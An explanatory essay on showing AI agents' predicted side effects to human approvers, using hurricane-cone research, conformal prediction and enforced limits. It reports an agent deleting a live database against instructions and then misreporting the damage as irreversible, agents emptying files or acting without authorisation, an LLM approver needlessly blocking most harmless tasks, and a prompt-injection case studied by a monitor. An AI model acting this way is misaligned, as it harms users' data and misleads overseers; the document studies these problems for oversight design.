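# Showing the Predicted Side Effects of AI Actions So That Approvers Read the Uncertainty Correctly

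## Side effects, forecasts of them, and the person who approves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can change files, send messages or delete rows from a database. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking a consequential step. That person sees a description of the proposed action and, in some research systems, a forecast of what else the action will change. Psychologists, meteorologists and chart designers have studied for years how people misread forecasts, especially maps of where a hurricane may go, and their findings are relevant to what an agent should show the person approving the action.

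### Agents and approval screens

Definitions of an agent vary, but most describe a loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a broad goal from a person and splits it into smaller tasks. The system acts by calling tools or other programs, observes the results and revises its plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on the system far less often than it acts.

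Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide a world-acting system into four parts: the model, the harness (the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, memory and credentials), the environment it acts on, and the user or institution whose authority it uses. This matters for approval because the damage an action can do depends heavily on the credentials in the harness, and even a weak model can be given very broad ones. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the people an action affects from those who ordered it. For example, a customer whose records an agent deletes has usually neither ordered nor approved the deletion.

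The approver is the person who allows or refuses what the agent proposes, and the approval screen is what that person sees when deciding. Nobody could approve every step, so designers ask for approval only at steps that matter. The companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, lists approval gates for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Under the more specific rules in UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, reading a code repository needs no approval, sending an email or publishing a grade needs a person's approval of that exact effect, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

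In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a change that deleted the records of roughly 2,400 executives and companies from a live database, despite repeated instructions to leave the code alone. No person had seen the exact change before it ran. The agent then reported that the damage could not be undone, but a restore worked.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change that an action causes beyond its intended result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the term into AI safety research. It describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list in advance everything else in the room that the robot might ruin.

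One remedy they discussed was to penalise any change from what would have happened had the robot done nothing. That baseline is hard to define, because a robot carrying a heavy box will drop it if it suddenly does nothing. Comparison with inaction nevertheless became the usual approach, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small test environments for such problems. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) attributed side effects to the agent's model of its surroundings, which is always incomplete. An incomplete model can also make estimates of side effects wrong.

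When present-day agents cause side effects, the thing damaged is usually a file. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to append one text file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that people can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent met the last condition by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. On 150 such tasks, current coding agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. The 37% doesn't show how often agents avoid harm in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the harm.

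*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects in a way a program can check. It compares the changes an agent made in email, calendar and ticket tools with those the user had authorised, and counts any unauthorised changes except routine bookkeeping. Across eleven models, such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most cases came from ambiguous requests, where the models acted when they should have asked.

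That count covers only the agent's own actions, but software can spread an authorised action further, as databases routinely do. IBM's *Using the ON DELETE CASCADE Option* explains that, with this option on, deleting a row in a parent table makes the server delete every row in the child table that belongs to it. For another database, Cockroach Labs' *foreign key* warns that a cascade does not list the objects it drops. An approver who sees the command and even the agent's full log of actions could therefore miss most of what happens.

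### Where the estimate comes from

The most exact estimate comes from a dry run, in which a program works out what it would change without changing anything. The list of differences between before and after is called a diff. Terraform, a tool engineers use to set up servers and databases, has a command for dry runs. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that the tool reads the current state of the remote systems, compares it with the configuration the engineer wants, and proposes the actions that would make the systems match it.

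The tool reads the current state and computes the differences, but HashiCorp warns that changes made before somebody applies the plan can make the final effect different. It also warns that an engineer who turns off the first step, the fresh reading of the systems, may get an incomplete or incorrect plan. The lecture slides address the delay by tying approval to one exact effect in one exact state. In their example, the approval expires after fifteen minutes, and the program rechecks just before it acts that everything the approver reviewed still holds.

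Many actions have no dry-run option. The same shell command can delete leftover build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the contents of a file that the command does not mention. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs the command before asking for approval. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works, cuts the network connection, and executes the command while recording file changes and connection attempts. It then summarises the record in a short report. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes; if not, it restores the snapshot. In one test, a command for updating a database also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The change in file size is an observed effect rather than a forecast, but somebody still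 has to work out what it means.

Reporting changes to files inside the container takes little guesswork, because the run that produced the report is also the run that takes effect. Effects outside the container still have to be guessed. Caper can record that a program tried to contact a server, but it cannot observe what the server would have done. A program may also behave differently on a later run, or delay its harm until then. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extends the trial to a whole task. The system makes local changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked everything together, and no rollback can recall a message after it leaves the outbox.

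Other simulations run a model of the system instead of the system itself. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) uses the term "forward model" for anything that predicts, before an action, the state it will lead to, including indirect effects. Its opening example is a database change that causes harm one or two steps later. In these simulations, at most the starting state is observed. The model predicts every later state, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that errors can accumulate over the predicted steps.

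A record of where data came from, called its lineage, has a narrower use. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. This case comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that logs each tool call independently of the agent's own account. When the agent writes a new file from several inputs, the monitor gives that file the recorded lineage of every input.

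The monitor observes files being read and written, but it only infers that sensitive content in one file may have come from another. This inference is deliberately cautious, since an input may have contributed nothing. Where the record has a gap, the monitor returns "unknown", which Hossain and colleagues keep separate from both "allowed" and "violation". An approver can use lineage to see what an outgoing file may contain, but not to predict how many people will open it.

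The remaining kind of forecast is written by a language model. It is easy to request and available for almost any action. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model the history so far, the proposed action, the safety rules and a number of steps to look ahead. The model returns a verdict of risky or not, the rules it expects the action to break, and a written reason. It can judge the distant step directly or predict the intermediate steps one by one. Either way, the forecast is not based on observed consequences. It becomes less reliable as the model looks further ahead, but it can still be as fluent and specific as a diff.

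Wu and colleagues tested the same approver with observed side effects and with side effects predicted by a model. They paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones that used the same request and command. With predicted effects, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With observed effects, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. The difference in harm amounts to four tasks out of 102. The researchers attribute the much larger difference in needless refusals to the doubt that a prediction leaves behind. Their approver was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would refuse as often or would simply believe the prediction.

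### A request to delete stale accounts

Suppose a company's agent tidies the customer database and proposes to delete accounts that no customer has used for a long time. If nothing goes wrong, it will delete about 1,200 accounts, with a 90% interval of 1,000 to 1,500. There is also a 2% chance that the deletion spreads to 40,000 records of live customers. These figures are invented, but this kind of failure is ordinary. A reseller's parent account may look unused because nobody logs in to it, even though the records of thousands of live customers are linked to it, and a cascading delete would remove those records too.

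Removing the stale accounts is the task itself. The side effects include deleting live customers' records and any account that the agent wrongly took for stale. A screen that gives one total for all deletions combines the intended deletions with the side effects.

The 1,200 is a point estimate, a single best guess. The range from 1,000 to 1,500 is an interval, and the 90% is its claimed coverage, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the stated range. If the agent made a hundred such requests and nothing went wrong, about ninety of the totals should fall between 1,000 and 1,500. Making the range uselessly wide is an easy way to get high coverage, so a coverage figure means little unless the width is given too. When the outcome is a place or a set of things, such as a stretch of coast or a group of database tables, the estimate gives a region instead of an interval. The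 term "predicted extent" covers both and means the range or region in which an estimate places the side effects.

A probability of 2% means that the event should happen in about two of every hundred situations like this one. A source of forecasts is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, at 2% and at the other probabilities it states. Checking this for rare events requires many cases. Even if the 2% is exactly right, there is a 36% chance that fifty such requests will include no disaster, and a company with that record might well conclude that the risk was imaginary.

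The interval and the 2% have to be read together, because neither alone gives the chance of deleting more than 1,500 records. If the 10% of ordinary runs that fall outside the interval split evenly between too few deletions and too many, 5% of ordinary runs exceed 1,500. Adding the runs in which the deletion spreads gives 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or about 7% of all runs. Most of these exceed 1,500 only slightly, with perhaps 1,600 records deleted, but the deletion spreads in between a quarter and a third of them. Such an unlikely outcome, far from the expected one and often the most harmful, is called a tail outcome. It raises the average over many requests to 1,200 + 0.02 × 40,000, or 2,000 records, which is above the interval.

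The number 1,500 could also be an enforced limit, a bound that software or hardware prevents the action from crossing. For example, an engineer might have set the database to cancel the whole operation if it touches more than 1,500 rows of any kind. IBM describes a related safeguard in which the server, by default, refuses to delete data that other tables refer to unless somebody has asked for cascading deletion. An enforced limit keeps the 40,000 records safe as long as the mechanism works, but if 1,500 is only a predicted extent, nothing stops the deletion there. Both could appear on an approval screen as "1,000 to 1,500 accounts", above the same button. What must the approver see to understand that 1,500 is not a ceiling?

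## What a drawn boundary promises and what it leaves out

In the account-deletion forecast, the boundary is at 1,500 because the range up to there covers enough of the likely outcomes to be called a 90% range. The best-documented boundary of this kind is the "cone of uncertainty" that the US National Hurricane Center publishes with its hurricane and tropical storm forecasts. The Center explains in detail how it draws the cone, and in 2026 it tested a different version alongside the usual one.

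### How the Hurricane Center draws the cone

Before 2002, hurricane maps showed only a line for the expected path of the storm's centre, and experts had to urge people not to fixate on it. The cone adds a region around that line. Forecasters mark where they expect the centre to be 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead, then place a circle around each point. To set each circle's radius, staff measure how far storms were from the positions given in the Center's official forecasts over the previous five years, and choose the radius that contains two-thirds of those distances. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out along the track, though the published map omits the circles.

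In 2026 the Atlantic radii ranged from 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours to 200 nautical miles (370 km) at five days, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026). The center has used the two-thirds rule since 2007, and before that it used the average error over the previous ten years (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

About one position in three therefore falls outside its circle by design. Better forecasts shrink the circle but do not change that share. The five-day Atlantic radius, for example, fell from 220 nautical miles in 2024 to 200 in 2026 as forecast errors got smaller.

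The risk also falls gradually across the edge. Suppose that errors in every direction follow the same bell curve. The chance that the storm's centre ends up more than k radii from the forecast point is then 3^(−k²), which is a third at the edge, 8% at one and a half radii and 1.2% at two. About 7.7% of positions would lie in the outermost tenth of the circle's radius, and 6.9% in a ring of the same width just outside. Real errors are less regular, but they also extend past the edge.

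Every storm in the same ocean basin gets the same circles for the whole season, however hard it is to predict. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) of 8 October reported that physics-based models predicted a track further west than AI models did. The circles for Isaias would have been the same size if all the models had agreed, so readers could learn about the disagreement only from the text.

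The cone covers only the position of the storm's centre, and damage can extend far beyond the cone. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, recalls that less than 36 hours before Hurricane Ian made landfall in 2022, the official forecast track pointed to Tampa Bay. Ian veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers. Its storm surge flooded the coast as far south as Naples, well outside the cone, and the hurricane killed at least 161 people.

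### The experimental cone of 2026

Many people think the storm can't go outside the cone. Robbie Berg, who coordinates warnings at the Center, told Henson that hurricanes leaving the cone were surprising people. A wider cone would reduce these surprises. Under the bell-curve assumption above, circles that contain 90% of positions need radii about 45% larger, or roughly 290 nautical miles at five days. Far more people would then be inside a cone year after year, often with no significant damage. Henson describes the two-thirds rule as a working compromise between too narrow and too broad.

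The experimental cone avoids part of that drawback by separating two kinds of error. Along-track error is how far the storm runs ahead of or behind the forecast, and cross-track error is how far it strays to the left or right. Along-track errors tend to be larger, especially four or five days ahead. A circle has the same radius in both directions, so it is wider than cross-track errors require and too short for along-track errors. In the experimental cone, the National Hurricane Center (2026) replaces each circle with an ellipse whose axes are based on the 90th percentile of each kind of error over the previous five years. Berg says the change adds more length than width.

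Much of that extra length doesn't show on the map because the ellipses overlap along the track. A longer ellipse at 72 hours mostly covers ground that its neighbours already cover, and only the last ellipse extends the outline forward. A reader can see from the cone's width how far the storm may stray sideways, but can hardly tell how early or late it may arrive.

The Center expects the storm's centre to fall inside each ellipse 90% of the time. Whether it does depends on how staff turn the two sets of errors into axes. If each axis were the 90th percentile of its own errors, the ellipse would usually hold less than 90% of positions, because a storm can be on time and still be too far to one side. With independent bell-curve errors, the ellipse would hold about 74% of positions, and the axes would have to reach roughly the 97th percentile for it to hold 90%. The Center says only that the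 axes are "based on" the 90th percentile, so the exact calculation is unclear.

Little feedback on the new cone is available so far. *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (Rhome, 2026) invited comments until 30 November 2026. Berg told Henson in June that conference audiences had received the cone well, but those audiences are probably among the people least likely to misread it. The public also had few occasions to use it during the Atlantic season. Only one of ten named storms became a hurricane, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026), although the eastern Pacific had twenty named storms.

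Ten storms are also too few to check the 90% figure. Even if the true coverage were 80%, there would be a 38% chance of seeing at most one miss in ten independent forecasts.

### What happens when ranges add up

An approval screen may show several ranges at once, perhaps one for accounts deleted, one for emails sent and one for minutes of downtime. An approver may also read ten such screens in a morning. If each range has 90% coverage and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold drops quickly:

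| Number of 90% ranges | Chance that all hold | Coverage each needs for a 90% chance that all hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |

The figure for ten ranges, 0.9^10 or about 35%, assumes that the ranges miss independently. If they always miss together, all ten hold 90% of the time. If no two ever miss together, the ten 10% chances add up to 100%, and one range is always wrong. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can give each range 99% coverage. The chance that at least one range misses is then at most 10%, however the errors are related.

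If a hurricane's forecast errors were independent from one time to the next, the storm would stay inside all eight circles of the ordinary forecast cone only 4% of the time. But the National Hurricane Center (2024) estimated that the entire five-day track stays inside the cone roughly 60–70% of the time. One reason is that a storm to the left of its forecast at 48 hours is usually still to the left at 60. The other is that the 60–70% figure excludes most timing errors, since a slow storm on the expected path can miss its circle and remain inside the cone.

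The two ways of counting are easy to confuse. A map caption in the Miami Herald (2026) described the experimental cone as having "a 90% chance of containing the storm’s path". The Center's 90% applies to each ellipse separately, and the share of whole tracks that stay inside the cone could be higher or lower.

Coverage also depends only on how often outcomes fall outside the interval, not on how far outside they fall. If the deletion in the account example could spread to 400,000 records instead of 40,000, the average would rise from 2,000 to 9,200, but the interval would still run from 1,000 to 1,500 and have the same coverage.

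Asking for higher coverage may not help. In the example, the interval covers 90% of runs in which nothing goes wrong and 88% of all runs. A forecaster could raise the 88% to 97% by widening the interval somewhat, but 40,000 would still lie far outside it. Above 98%, a single unbroken range has to include some of the disasters. It would then stretch from about 1,000 to more than 40,000, and an approver could no longer tell from it what usually happens.

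For some hazards, a forecast of only the upper end is more useful. The Hurricane Center's map of potential storm-surge flooding shows, for each place, the water level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. An approver worried about deleting too much could use a similar figure, since half of the outcomes that fall outside a 90% interval may be on the harmless side. The figure would still not show how far the outcome could exceed it in the remaining 10% of cases.

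### Ranges with a proven average coverage

The Hurricane Center collects past errors and finds the distance that contains the desired share of them. Conformal prediction is a general statistical method built on much the same idea, with a proof of when it works. It can be added to any prediction model, even one whose workings are hidden. It produces a range for a numerical forecast and a set of possible answers for a multiple-choice question, such as which skin disease a photograph shows. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and examines what people can do with its results.

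Suppose the company has records of 99 earlier clean-ups that nobody used to train the forecasting model. For each one, it calculates the difference between the forecast and the true number of deletions, then sorts these errors by size. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 300 and the next forecast is 1,200, the range runs from 900 to 1,500.

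The proof requires the new clean-up to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the hundred cases doesn't affect their probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. In at least 90 of those ranks, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual result. The proof doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the model is good, although a bad model will produce wide ranges. With fewer than nine past cases, the only range that the method can justify at 90% coverage is an unlimited one, and a limited range at 99% coverage requires at least 99 cases.

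The nine largest errors do not affect the range. If 2% of clean-ups spread to live customers, about two of the 99 clean-ups on record would be disasters, and both would normally be among those nine. The range would be the same whether the forecasts for those two were off by 400 records or by 40,000.

The proven coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose nine in ten clean-ups involve ordinary accounts and one in ten involves resellers whose accounts are linked to many customers. A range that holds for 95% of the first group and only 45% of the second has 90% coverage overall, but an approver who expected 90% for a reseller's account would be badly wrong. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each case without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Guarantees for groups chosen in advance are possible, but they take more data. Some applied papers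 wrongly describe the average guarantee as "personalized".

The average is also taken over different possible sets of past records. With 99 records, a company's true coverage will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. Quadrupling the number of records halves that difference.

Exchangeability can also fail without anyone noticing. If engineers link more tables to the customer accounts after the last recorded clean-up, the old errors come from a database that behaved differently. Hullman and colleagues describe versions of the method that give different weights to past cases or adjust the range after recent misses, but adjusting the range after a miss doesn't help the approver who already allowed that deletion.

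Even a range with accurate coverage isn't enough to decide what to do, because it doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. How best to use it depends on the user's goals. Kiyani and colleagues, whose result Hullman and colleagues discuss, proved that one kind of cautious user should choose the action whose worst outcome within the range is least bad. This user wants a limit on losses that holds with a chosen probability, here 90%, so the rule ignores how bad the other 10% of outcomes could be. An approver who followed it would prepare for 1,500 deletions and ignore the possibility of 40,000.

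There is some evidence that people benefit from these sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. A conformal set can grow when the model is less certain, so its size serves as a warning. The result supports varying the range with the difficulty of the case, which the Hurricane Center does not do from storm to storm. But an accuracy score counts a small mistake and a disaster equally, so the trial doesn't show how people handle rare, severe outcomes.

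Agents and robots raise another difficulty because each step changes the situation for the next. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot that handles objects should ask for help. The robot's control program proposes several movements, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then scores these predictions against the instruction, and conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of acceptable choices, which can include "none of the above". If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains more than one choice, the robot asks the user what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks for further training.

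Since the steps are not independent, Yuan and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. For each practice task, they take the lowest probability that the vision-language model gave to any correct choice at any step, and they use these values to set the threshold. The chosen error rate then applies to complete tasks, which avoids the multiplication in the table above. The guarantee still holds for only a share of the tasks that resemble the practice ones, so someone standing next to the robot can't tell from it whether the next movement is one of the exceptions.

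### Limits that stop the action

Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen can make expensive mistakes, such as approving the wrong payment. *SafeGround*, by Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), describes a check that asks the model for the same click ten times and measures how widely the answers scatter. If the scatter exceeds a limit, the system passes the task to a stronger model. The method uses practice examples to set this limit so that, with high probability, the share of wrong clicks among the accepted ones stays below a level the user chooses. In one reported result, that level was 34%.

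Wang and colleagues write that the mechanism "explicitly limits the risk of erroneous actions". It limits how often accepted clicks are wrong, but an accepted click can still approve a payment of any size, and a wrong click on a blank part of the screen counts the same as one on the payment button.

An enforced limit applies in every case. If an agent pays with a $500 prepaid card that allows no overdraft, a $501 purchase fails, however unlikely anyone thought that purchase was. If the agent's database account has no permission to write to the billing tables, the database rejects any change it attempts there, even when the agent is certain the change is right. A forecast that the agent will probably spend less than $500 does not stop it from spending more, whether the forecast's coverage is 90% or 99.9%.

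Only an enforced limit can be drawn as a hard line without misleading the approver, because a predicted extent has no actual boundary for the line to match. This is one reason fan charts use bands of shading instead of a single edge.

Even a hard line is accurate only to the extent that it is enforced. A limit of 1,500 rows protects the live customers only if the database counts the rows that a cascade removes. If it counts just the accounts named in the command, the cascade can delete all 40,000 other records while the count stays at 1,200. A cap of $100 per purchase allows fifty purchases of $100 unless the total is also capped. Removing write permission from the agent's own account does little if the agent can call another program that has it. If the agent can change a limit with its own credentials, the limit works only as long as the agent chooses not to change it.

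Instructions are not enforced limits either. The orders given to the Replit agent did not take away its access to the records.

An enforced limit restricts how much an action can change, but the changes it permits may still be harmful. Even if a cap of 1,500 rows works, an agent can delete 1,400 active customers' accounts. The approver therefore also needs the forecast to judge what is likely to happen below the cap.

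The cap should also be higher than the top of the forecast range. If the database cancels every deletion above 1,500 rows, most of those it cancels will be ordinary clean-ups that came out slightly larger than expected. Staff who keep seeing harmless requests fail may well raise the cap or turn it off. In this example, a cap of 2,000 would let nearly all the ordinary clean-ups through and still stop the deletion from reaching 40,000 records.

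## Reading the edge as the line between danger and safety

A reader who mistakes a predicted extent for an enforced limit will think everything beyond its edge is safe. Psychologists have studied a milder form of this mistake, the containment effect, in which people judge places just inside a drawn boundary to be at far more risk than places just outside it.

The risk falls gradually across the edge of the hurricane cone, so a town just outside it is in almost as much danger as one just inside.

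### Sensible behaviour that looks the same

People are right to worry less about places farther from the forecast track, because the risk falls with distance. They also need a cutoff, since a town either evacuates or doesn't. If an evacuation costs $1 million and failing to evacuate before a direct hit costs $20 million, evacuating is worth the money whenever the chance of a hit is above 5%. A mayor who followed this rule would evacuate at 5.1% but not at 4.9%. An observer could easily mistake that abrupt switch for the containment effect.

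Redrawing the cone helps to show whether the mayor is treating its edge as the line between danger and safety. A cut-off based on the costs and the forecast should stay the same if the Hurricane Center draws the same forecast with a 90% cone instead of a two-thirds cone. If the cut-off moves outwards with the edge, the mayor is relying on the edge.

Another check is to compare narrow and wide forecasts. A wide forecast spreads the same total chance over more coast, so each town gets less of it. Suppose somebody evacuates every town at or above a fixed level of risk, set at a tenth of the highest risk in a narrow forecast. If the possible tracks follow a bell curve, the cut-off in that forecast is 2.1 standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the middle. If the spread doubles, the cut-off is 1.8 of the wider forecast's standard deviations from the middle, and if it triples, 1.6. Someone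 who always stops evacuating at the drawn edge, however wide the forecast, therefore isn't applying a fixed level of risk.

### What Floridians made of the cone

After four hurricanes struck Florida within two months in 2004, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues gathered evidence on how people had read the cone (*Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, 2007). They interviewed television meteorologists, analysed 101 newspaper articles, read 962 comments sent to the National Weather Service about its hurricane graphics, and drew on a government survey about Hurricane Charley, the first of the four storms.

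Charlotte County was inside the forecast cone for four days before Hurricane Charley hit it. But for more than a day, the line through the middle of the cone pointed to Tampa Bay, well to the north. It moved to Charlotte County less than two hours before landfall. In similar risk zones, 53% of residents around Tampa Bay evacuated, compared with 31% on the southwest coast, which includes Charlotte County. About half of the southwest coast residents who stayed said they would have left if Charley had seemed likely to hit them directly.

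These people were inside the boundary, so they had misread the center line rather than the edge. Of the press articles, 42% told readers not to focus on that line. Max Mayfield, then director of the Hurricane Center, joked that the advice belonged on his tombstone. Removing the line may not be enough, though, since one person who commented on a version with only dots wrote that they had "mentally connected the dots".

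Broad and colleagues also write that many people outside the cone assumed the storm would not affect them, but they give no percentage and do not claim that the graphic caused anyone to stay. The 962 comments came from people who chose to respond, and the researchers could not tell how representative the comments were.

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2022) reports a later survey, from 2019, that measured how common this belief is. The survey showed the graphic to 2,847 Florida residents, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had them mark statements about it as true or false. Forty-eight percent wrongly believed that no damage was predicted outside the cone, and the same share wrongly believed that the cone showed every possible path of the storm's centre.

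It is easy to read too much into these figures, because people who guess get about half of true-or-false questions wrong. An error rate of 48% could mean that nearly half of the respondents firmly believed the storm could not leave the cone, or that almost all of them were guessing. Some clearly knew more, since 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly, and guessing alone would produce about 6%.

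Answers to another question look close to random. The map marks a storm's strength with one of four letters. When asked which letter would worry them most, 29% of respondents chose D, for a tropical depression (the weakest), and 26% chose M, for a major hurricane. Random choices would give 25% each. The sample was also better educated than Florida's population and had few older people. I would therefore not quote the 48% as the share of Floridians who think the cone is a limit, but the result does show that forecasters can't assume the public knows it isn't one.

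Long experience doesn't reliably prevent the misunderstanding. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020) includes a survey of 509 decision-makers in shipping, energy, transport and tourism, nearly two-thirds of whom had worked for more than 20 years. Some also thought the cone showed all possible tracks. Those whose organisations had suffered extensive damage in an earlier storm were more likely to know that a hurricane can do harm outside the cone.

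### Evacuation decisions in the laboratory

Surveys show what people believe about a graphic, but not whether its edge changes their decisions. Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, tested this by showing the same forecasts either as a simplified cone or as 18 small squares that moved quickly from the storm towards the coast, each along a different possible track. Twelve squares stayed within the area the cone would have covered, and six went outside it. The participants were psychology students in Colorado, where hurricanes are not a danger. They were told that the cone contained 67% of the predicted paths.

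In the first experiment, 15 students set the size of the zone to evacuate. For the narrowest cone, which was 70 miles across, they made the zone an estimated 27 miles wider after seeing the moving tracks than after seeing the cone. In the researchers' statistical model, this gap shrinks to about 11 miles for the widest cone, which was 140 miles across. The students widened the zone by about five miles for every ten miles of extra cone width, but by only about three miles when the moving tracks spread out by the same amount. This would make sense if they used the cone's outline as a guide to size, although someone who ignored the outline would also have reason to widen the zone.

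In the second experiment, students saw one town at a time and decided whether to evacuate it, which is closer to the choice an ordinary resident faces. With both displays, they evacuated towns well inside the cone's area about 95% of the time. Beyond the edge, they evacuated 8% of towns when they saw the cone and 39% when they saw the moving tracks. The point at which they evacuated half of the towns was just past the edge with the cone, but farther out with the moving tracks, where a few tracks still appeared.

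The same people judged the same forecasts with the same description of the costs, so the display must have moved their cut-off. The experiment can't show which cut-off was better, because the instructions said that both kinds of mistake were costly but gave no amounts. Evacuating 39% of the outer towns may have been too much.

The switch from evacuating to staying was also more abrupt with the cone when the forecast had a medium or wide spread. At the narrowest spread, there was no significant difference.

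Only eight students contributed to these results, because four of the original twelve did not finish. Each of the eight made 108 decisions with each display, which measures their own behaviour fairly well but gives little information about how common it is. Even if all eight had relied on the edge, a sample of eight would produce that result about 5% of the time if only 69% of people relied on it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a drawn edge can change decisions, but the 8% and 39% are poor estimates for the wider public.

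*The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, a follow-up study by Witt, Clegg and colleagues, tested whether people familiar with hurricanes do better. It compared 20 students in Pensacola, Florida, with 22 in Colorado. About six months earlier, forecasts for Hurricane Sally had placed Pensacola inside the cone, then on its boundary, and then just outside. Sally turned, came ashore about 30 miles to the west, and closed the Pensacola campus for ten days.

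The Florida students nevertheless put their cut-off at the cone's edge. They evacuated 78% of the towns inside it and 21% of those outside, even though the instructions warned that hazardous conditions could occur outside the cone. The Colorado students' cut-off was farther out. Both groups evacuated towns farther from the centre when they saw moving tracks.

Floridians' experience, rather than a misreading of the edge, may explain part of this. They have lived through many false alarms and know what an evacuation involves, so they may require a higher risk before telling a town to leave. The Florida students' cut-off was also closer in than the Colorado students' when both groups saw moving tracks, which suggests a general reluctance to evacuate.

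Students familiar with the cone kept their cut-off at its edge whether the forecast was narrow, medium or wide. Reluctance to evacuate doesn't explain this. If they had used a fixed level of risk, their cut-off would have moved closer to the middle, measured in standard deviations, as the forecast widened. Witt and colleagues concluded that these students tended to judge towns by their position relative to the cone, without drawing different information from its width. The constant cut-off is stronger evidence for the containment effect than a low evacuation rate outside the edge, although it comes from only 20 people.

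### Phone maps and bar charts

Similar errors occur with displays unrelated to storms. McKenzie, Hegarty and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the effectiveness of different visualizations for judgments of positional uncertainty*, studied the blue circle that a phone's map draws around the phone's estimated location. Participants saw a known location and two phones' estimates of it, and judged which phone had done better. Some saw evenly coloured circles with crisp borders, and others saw circles that faded towards the outside. People who saw crisp borders tended to follow simple rules, such as whether the location fell inside the circle, while the choices of those who saw faded circles came closer to a statistical judgement that weighs distance against spread.

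Even an edge that marks the middle of the data can mislead. On a bar chart of averages, the top of the bar is the average, so if the data are symmetrical, values slightly above and slightly below it should be about equally likely. But Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar graphs depicting averages are perceptually misinterpreted*, found that people judged the lower value, which lies inside the bar, to be more likely. They called this the within-the-bar bias. When the bars hung down from the top of the chart, the higher values were inside, and people judged those more likely instead. The bias also appeared on charts with error bars, the thin lines that show uncertainty around an average.

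If an approval screen shows 1,200 expected deletions as a solid bar, an approver might think 1,100 deletions more likely than 1,300, even if the two are equally likely under the forecast. The approver could then underestimate the chance of deleting too much.

### Tornado warning areas

US forecasters issue tornado warnings for an area outlined on a map, and official guidance tells people to take shelter only if they are inside it. Unlike the edge of the hurricane cone, this outline is meant to show who should act. Sherman-Morris, Senkbeil and Vaughn (2022), in *How Close is Close Enough*, explain that people's estimates of the risk should drop to nearly zero outside it. Researchers have measured a smaller drop than intended, although the effect should be strongest here if readers always took an outline for a limit.

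In *Perceptions and Expected Immediate Reactions to Severe Storm Displays*, Jon, Huang and Lindell asked 167 students in Seattle to imagine staying at a motel in Iowa. The students rated the chance of a tornado striking the motel at each of 23 positions relative to the warning area. About 60 of them saw only the plain outline of the area. Their ratings were highest at the centre, lower inside the far and side edges, lower still just outside, and lowest farther away. At the most distant position, 41% of all the students still rated a strike as more likely than "extremely unlikely", the lowest rating.

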